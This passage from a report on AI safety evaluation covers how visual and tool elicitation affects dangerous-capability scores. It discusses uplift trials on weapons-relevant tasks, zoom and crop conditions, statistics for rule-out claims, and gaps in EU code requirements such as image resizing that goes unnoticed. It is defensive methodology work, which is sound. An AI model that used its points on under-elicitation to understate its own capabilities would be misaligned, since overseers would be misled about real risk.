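Better perception adds to the danger only if poor perception was holding a harmful project back. The evidence from Anthropic's biology and chemistry testing points mostly to other obstacles. More than a dozen experts probed Mythos Preview for help with catastrophic weapons, and the typical expert gave it a two on a scale from zero to four, meaning that it saves meaningful time. Their main complaints were that it favored complicated plans over simple ones, was too confident in speculative ideas and failed to challenge bad assumptions.

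Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 reported similar problems, along with arithmetic errors, invented citations and difficulty writing correct notation for molecules. Anthropic expects better prompting and supporting software to fix some of these, so they may be partly under-elicitation too. But a larger image would not correct a bad plan or an invented citation. For the design of new weapons, Anthropic describes limits in judgement and originality, so a higher score on an image test would be weak evidence that a model had overcome them.

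A model's visual perception may matter more for novices trying to repeat known work. Experienced scientists recognise many problems by looking, but a novice may not know which details to describe in words. A model that could interpret a photograph of the novice's work might supply some of that practical knowledge. The novice's manual skill, materials and equipment would still limit what they could do, and recognising a mistake in a photograph does not guarantee that the model or the novice can correct it.

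It is uncertain how much this would help, because experts disagree about how important hands-on skill is. Anthropic notes that the experts it surveyed generally consider it important, though some think its value as a barrier to misuse may be overstated. The company has funded longer studies of the question.

Uplift trials could provide more direct evidence. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult but published task in virology. Experts checked each protocol for 18 mistakes, any of which would make it fail. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

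Anthropic also ran the model alone five times with a wider set of tools, to check whether the human participants had failed to use its full capabilities. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, about the same. This suggests that more tools alone would not have removed most of the errors in that task. It does not rule out a benefit from image tools, because Anthropic does not describe which tools were available or whether the task involved images.

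The groups in that trial did not differ in whether they could show the model images, so the result can't separate the effect of image input from the model's general help. The participants also wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so the trial left out the stage at which a photograph of something going wrong would be most useful. Anthropic points out that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

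A trial to isolate the effect of image input would need at least two groups with the same model, amount of time and practical task, using harmless materials. One group could send the model photographs, while the other could only describe what they saw. The difference in their success would measure the value of images. With about ten people in each group, as in Anthropic's trials, only a large difference would stand out from the variation between participants, so a finding of no clear benefit would be reassuring only if it came from a much larger trial.

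## Measuring the gap and deciding what a low score rules out

To find out why a model scored low on a visual test, an evaluator can ask it the same questions under several conditions, adding one thing at a time. Ge and colleagues used this design, but some of their conditions required access to the models' internal tokens. The sequence below needs only a service that accepts images and lets the model call tools. The scores are invented examples for a 200-question test. The prompt, the marking and the number of attempts stay the same throughout, and the last four conditions include the full image at the highest resolution.

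| Condition | Example score | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 22% | Chance | Answers available from the text |
| Default image | 46% | No image | What the image adds in the standard test |
| Highest resolution | 57% | Default image | Loss caused by the default settings |
| Fixed tiles and an overview | 60% | Highest resolution | Benefit of looking at each part separately, minus harm from splitting the picture |
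| Sham crop | 58% | Highest resolution | Effect of a second image and a longer prompt |
| Zoom tool | 72% | Sham crop | Content of the crops the model chose, plus the extra steps |
| Zoom tool and code | 75% | Zoom tool | Measuring, filtering and calculating |
| Oracle crop | 83% | Zoom tool | Cost of having to find the detail |

The elicitation gap between the default image and the zoom tool with code is 29 points, 11 of which come from a resolution setting that any user can change.

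Two of the comparisons skip a row. Subtracting the tiles score from the sham score would reveal little, because the two conditions differ in several ways. The oracle crop should be compared with the plain zoom tool because neither setup includes code.

One random region per question is usually enough for the sham crop. When Ge and colleagues placed every sham crop a second time, 95% of the failures on object questions and 99% of those on text questions kept the same explanation. A single sham crop does not control for the extra steps that a zoom tool allows, so the evaluator also needs a run in which the tool returns random regions.

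The gain from each change depends on the order in which the evaluator makes the changes. If the evaluator adds the zoom tool while the image is still at its default size, the tool may recover most of the 11 points that a higher resolution would have added, and raising the resolution afterwards will seem useless.

Even with an oracle crop, this model gets 17% of the questions wrong. It may misrecognise the detail, reason badly or lack the necessary knowledge, or the answer key may be wrong. Anthropic cites a score of 92.5% on CharXiv Reasoning, but considers the benchmark nearly saturated after allowing for faulty answer keys and unanswerable questions.

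Replacing the image with words can separate vision from knowledge. In *GAMUT*, a test of how complete a model's factual answers are, the questions are about a subject shown in a picture. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a version with 1,806 questions that name the subject in text instead. Nearly every model scored 10 to 20 points higher on this version, so having to recognise the subject lowered most models' scores by a similar amount. An evaluator could do the same with a virology test by describing each figure in words. But whoever writes the description decides which details matter, which makes the question easier than the original.

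### Scores that don't need the image

A no-image run can expose the opposite error, a score that overstates what a model perceives. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used test of college-level knowledge, without the pictures. MMMU's successor, MMMU-Pro, omits questions that models could answer from the text and raises the number of options from four to ten.

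Newer tests vary widely in how many questions models can answer without the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions with the images removed. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Pooling the five models' answers makes that figure higher than any single model's score would be, partly because some questions were yes-or-no and easy to guess. Scores on *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test covering many subjects, fell by more than half without the images, from 45.2% to 20.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 21.3% to 9.8% for GPT-5 Mini.

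Without the images, current frontier models can still fail almost completely on questions that depend on them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed, passed only four of them on all three attempts. One task asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. Astra answered that the conductor was too far away, which happened to match the answer key. Another asks what created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing and what visible evidence supports the answer. The wording already suggests a flood, and Astra invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence, so a plausible description of a picture doesn't prove that the model used it.

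Guessing makes no-image scores look more alarming than they are. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for it with a ratio called blind retention:

blind retention = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 40% without them on questions with four options. It seems to keep two-thirds of its score, but after subtracting the 25% it would get by guessing from both scores, it keeps only 15 / 35, or 43%. This correction can change the ranking of tests or widen the gap between them. Without images, a small model kept 83% of its raw score on BLINK, a set of perception tasks, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends much more on the images.

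Evaluators can also remove the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish visual test, includes runs without the image and runs without the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses every combination, including the answer options alone. A model that does well with only the options is using a pattern in how the test's makers wrote them.

A no-image run can also be badly elicited. In the five-model study, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of questions when it wasn't shown the images and 38% when it was, possibly because the researchers allowed only 128 tokens of output. Counting those blanks as wrong would have made the test seem to depend on vision more than it does. The researchers compared only questions with usable answers in both conditions. That left 805 for GPT-5.5, which they describe as a small, non-random sample.

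Fine-tuning needs its own control, because training can teach a model patterns in the text. *Benchmark Designers* reports that a language model's score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, rose 17.9 points after the model trained on part of the test's text and answered the rest. The model received no images. An evaluator could easily attribute a similar gain in a fine-tuned multimodal model to better vision. Training a second copy without the images shows how much of the gain comes from text alone.

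Questions that a model can answer without the image do not exaggerate how much it could help a misuser, because a correct answer is useful to that person either way. They do make the test less sensitive to how well the model handles images. In the example above, if the 22% of questions answered correctly without an image stay correct in every condition, the 29-point gap comes entirely from the other 78%, where it is 29 / 0.78, or about 37 points.

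### How certain a gap is

Because every condition uses the same questions, an evaluator can compare the answers one by one. Let b be the number of questions that the stronger setup fixed, c the number that it broke, and n the total. Score each fixed question as +1, each broken one as −1 and the rest as 0. The elicitation gap is the average of these values, (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

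The true gap usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured gap, if the questions are a fair sample of the kind the evaluator cares about.

On Chartography, Claude Fable 5 scored 29% without the zoom tool and 73% with it, so b − c = 44. Yasser and Abrams do not give b and c separately. If the tool broke no answers, then b is 44 and the standard error is

√(44 − 44²/100) / 100 ≈ 5.0 percentage points

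At the other extreme, the tool could have made 27 correct answers wrong and fixed 71 wrong ones, which gives a standard error of 8.9 points. The gap would then be uncertain by about 17 points in either direction but still far above zero.

The missing numbers matter more when the gap is small. Pixel Reasoner, one of the open models trained to zoom, got seven more V\* questions right with its tool than without it, a gain of 3.7 points. If the tool fixed seven answers and broke none, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gain is probably real. If it fixed 20 and broke 13, the standard error is 3.0 points and the gain could easily be luck. Publishing b and c would show which case applies.

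Repeating the test reduces the noise from a model answering differently each time, but not the uncertainty from having only 100 or 200 questions. With five runs, the evaluator averages each question's results under each setup, takes the difference, and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences across questions. If several questions share one figure, this standard error understates the uncertainty.

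### The best of many attempts

An evaluator who tries ten setups and reports the highest score will overstate the gap, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose all ten setups have a true score of 50% on a 100-question test, so each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. In practice the overstatement is smaller, because setups tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones right and wrong.

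Choosing the best of several answers to each question inflates the score more. A model that guesses on a question with two options has a 7 in 8 chance of being right at least once in three attempts. In the run without images, GPT-6 Astra passed 4 tasks if every attempt had to succeed and 67 if one success was enough.

The same effect appears in tests that reward real skill. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of using websites, with one attempt at each, and 74.0% when one success in five attempts was enough. If an evaluator compared one standard run with the best of five zoom runs, several points of the difference might come from the extra attempts. The standard, zoom and sham setups should therefore all get the same number of attempts.

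Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is realistic when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Someone using a model to read a blurred label cannot tell which of five answers is right, so the model's most common answer is a fairer measure for that user. The any-of-five results that the Future of Life Institute recorded for weapons tests are realistic only if someone misusing the model could check the answers.

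Choosing the setup with the highest score inflates that score, and held-out questions correct for this. The evaluator compares all the setups on half of the questions, then measures the best one once on the other half. The second score is a fair estimate for the chosen setup, but its standard error is about 40% larger because it uses half as many questions.

Cross-validation uses the questions more efficiently. The evaluator divides 200 questions into five groups of 40, chooses a setup using four groups, and scores it on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each group has been used for scoring once. Every question then counts toward the final score, under a setup the evaluator chose without using that question.

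Reporting the best of several setups inflates the score through luck, which makes a claim that the model falls below a threshold more conservative. If the highest score from ten setups is still well below the threshold, the evaluator can report that score as it is. The held-out score matters when the best result is above the threshold and the evaluator has to decide whether the model really crossed it.

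### When a low score supports a rule-out claim

A rule-out claim needs a measured score, an allowance for chance and an allowance for methods that nobody tried:

score of strongest setup + 1.645 × SE + margin < threshold

SE is the standard error of the score itself. The first two terms give the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The margin allows for better prompts, crops, tools or training that someone misusing the model might find later.

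The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on FigQA, a set of questions about biology figures, show why the strongest setup has to come first. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 58.5% without tools and 75.1% with them. The expert score is 77.0%. Suppose a developer had set the expert score as its threshold, and Anthropic had used the same 181 public questions as in its later card for Opus 4.8.

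Without tools, the model is 18.5 points short. The standard error is at most 3.7 points, so the upper limit is about 64.5%, which leaves 12.5 points for untried methods. The crop tool and Python together added 16.6 points, more than that whole margin, which a developer might have considered generous. The confidence interval was correct for the single-pass score, but it measures chance variation, not the quality of the setup, so it could not have revealed this gain.

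With tools, the shortfall is 1.9 points, or about three and a half questions out of 181. Anthropic averaged its FigQA scores over five runs, so the standard error is between 1.4 points, if the model is equally likely to get any question right, and 3.2 points, if it gives the same answers in every run. The 95% interval extends at least 2.8 points on each side, so the shortfall cannot be distinguished from zero. The one-sided upper limit is between 77.5% and 80.4%, which is above the threshold before adding any margin. In Anthropic's first test, the same model scored slightly above the experts. The expert score also has its own error, which adds to the uncertainty.

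These results don't show that Opus 4.6 equals a human expert at reading figures. They show that the test can't rule it out.

The score with tools also better predicted how the next model would perform. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on FigQA in a single pass, close to Opus 4.6's score with tools and about 21 points above Opus 4.6's single-pass score. Part of the rise may come from Opus 4.7's higher image limit. A developer relying on the single-pass score would have had little warning that its next release would outperform the experts.

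### How large the margin should be

No standard margin fits every visual test, because tools help much more on some tests than on others. Anthropic measured these scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without Python tools:

| Test | Without tools | With tools | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro, varied charts and infographics | 69.4% | 72.3% | 2.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 82.3% | 87.9% | 5.6 |
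| LAB-Bench FigQA | 80.4% | 87.3% | 6.9 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |
| ChartMuseum, charts that require visual comparison | 75.8% | 89.7% | 13.9 |

A margin based on ChartQAPro would be far too small for ChartMuseum, even though both consist of questions about charts. A better guide is how much later methods raised earlier models' scores on the same test or a very similar one. If the evaluator has already used those methods, the margin only needs to cover possible gains from newer ones.

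It also has to cover mistakes in the evaluator's own software. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic fixed a bug that affected its zoom tool when the model sent several actions together, and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested earlier models and concluded that it had underreported their scores on OSWorld, a computer-use test. Anthropic had the expertise and the incentive to show high scores, so evaluators with less of either should expect similar errors.

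A model sometimes scores higher with fewer resources. Anthropic turned off extended reasoning when it tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, because the model did better without it. In a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at its high effort setting and $2,992 at the maximum. An evaluator who turns every setting up may therefore miss the best score.

Many safety thresholds are not defined by a number. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help with developing new chemical and biological weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. A low score can support the claim that a model is below such a threshold only if there is also an argument that a model scoring that low could not do the harmful work. That argument may fail even when the score measures the skill accurately, if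 a misuser can work around the model's weakness.

Anthropic also draws on uplift trials, expert testing and outside assessments, and it evaluates several versions of a model during training. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A weakness in any one test matters more when a model is closer to the threshold.

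### What current rules ask of evaluators

The most detailed public requirements are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission code discussed at the start. Besides elicitation that matches misusers and expected use, its third appendix covers:

- internal and external validity, and reproducible results;
- qualified evaluators with access to the model's internal workings where appropriate;
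- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most evaluations;
- computing budgets that allow long runs and repeats;
- independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

Because the appendix doesn't mention images, an evaluator could satisfy its wording on tools, prompts and computing time while sending the model every photograph at a seventh of its original pixel count. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation should prevent this, but only if someone notices the resizing.

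Under the code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If the old model was tested on a visual benchmark at full resolution and the new one with shrunken images, the new model could be more capable despite an equal score. Developers should allow a wide safety margin for measurement error when comparing the scores, according to the code. Using the same image sizes and tools for both models would remove this particular error.

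Full evaluations under the appendix come before release. The code also allows lighter tests during development. These need not meet the same standard, so a low score from one is weaker evidence.

These requirements apply to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. Developers that don't sign may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). METR's older guidelines mention better use of vision input but don't give settings or procedures.

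### Whether strong elicitation exaggerates the risk

A developer may object that few misusers would build a careful zoom loop, test ten prompts and fine-tune the model, so a score obtained that way reflects a threat that hardly exists. Large safety margins also have drawbacks, and Song and colleagues want more precise risk measurement partly to reduce the need for such margins.

The objection is much weaker against a zoom tool than against fine-tuning. Anyone can copy the code that Yasser and Abrams published, and using it on Chartography added less than a dollar per question, which a person with one photograph would hardly notice. Many users don't need the code, because they can crop the photograph on their phone or use a model that crops images itself.

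This objection is stronger against methods that need the model's weights when only the developer has them, scores that give credit for one lucky answer in many attempts, and oracle crops when the user doesn't know where in the image the answer is. A developer can report such results separately.

Much of the disagreement disappears once evaluators state which kind of user each score represents. A rule-out claim has to cover the most capable misuser in the scenario, because one such person could be enough to cause the harm. Risk also depends on materials, skill, motive and safeguards, so no score measures it alone. A developer that thinks these factors reduce the risk should argue that openly instead of relying on a low score from a weak test.

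### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a low visual score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. A report should include:

- **Images:** the original sizes, the sizes the model received, the file format, the resolution setting and the visual-token budget. If the provider doesn't publish how it resizes images, the report should include the date and model version, because defaults change.
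- **Tools:** whether the model could zoom, run code, open the image file or search the web, with the call limit and what happened when the model reached it.
- **Controls:** the chance score, the no-image score and at least one result with sham crops.
- **Paired results:** the number of questions, the number of runs, and how many answers each stronger setup fixed and broke.
- **Search for the best setup:** how many setups the evaluator tried, and whether the final score comes from questions that played no part in the choice.
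- **Unanswered questions:** refusals, empty replies, formatting errors and unfinished searches, counted separately from wrong answers.
- **Model and marking:** whether the model had its safeguards, who or what marked the answers, and whether the marker changed since earlier tests.
- **The rule-out claim:** the threshold, the upper confidence limit, the margin with the reason for its size, and the misuser whose abilities the setup was meant to match.

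Most of these items would fit in a short table and reveal nothing dangerous. Some, such as the exact prompts that raised a score on a weapons test, could help someone misuse a model. Developers that signed the EU code already have to report on their risk assessments to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models. They could put the sensitive details in those reports and publish the image sizes, tools and paired counts.
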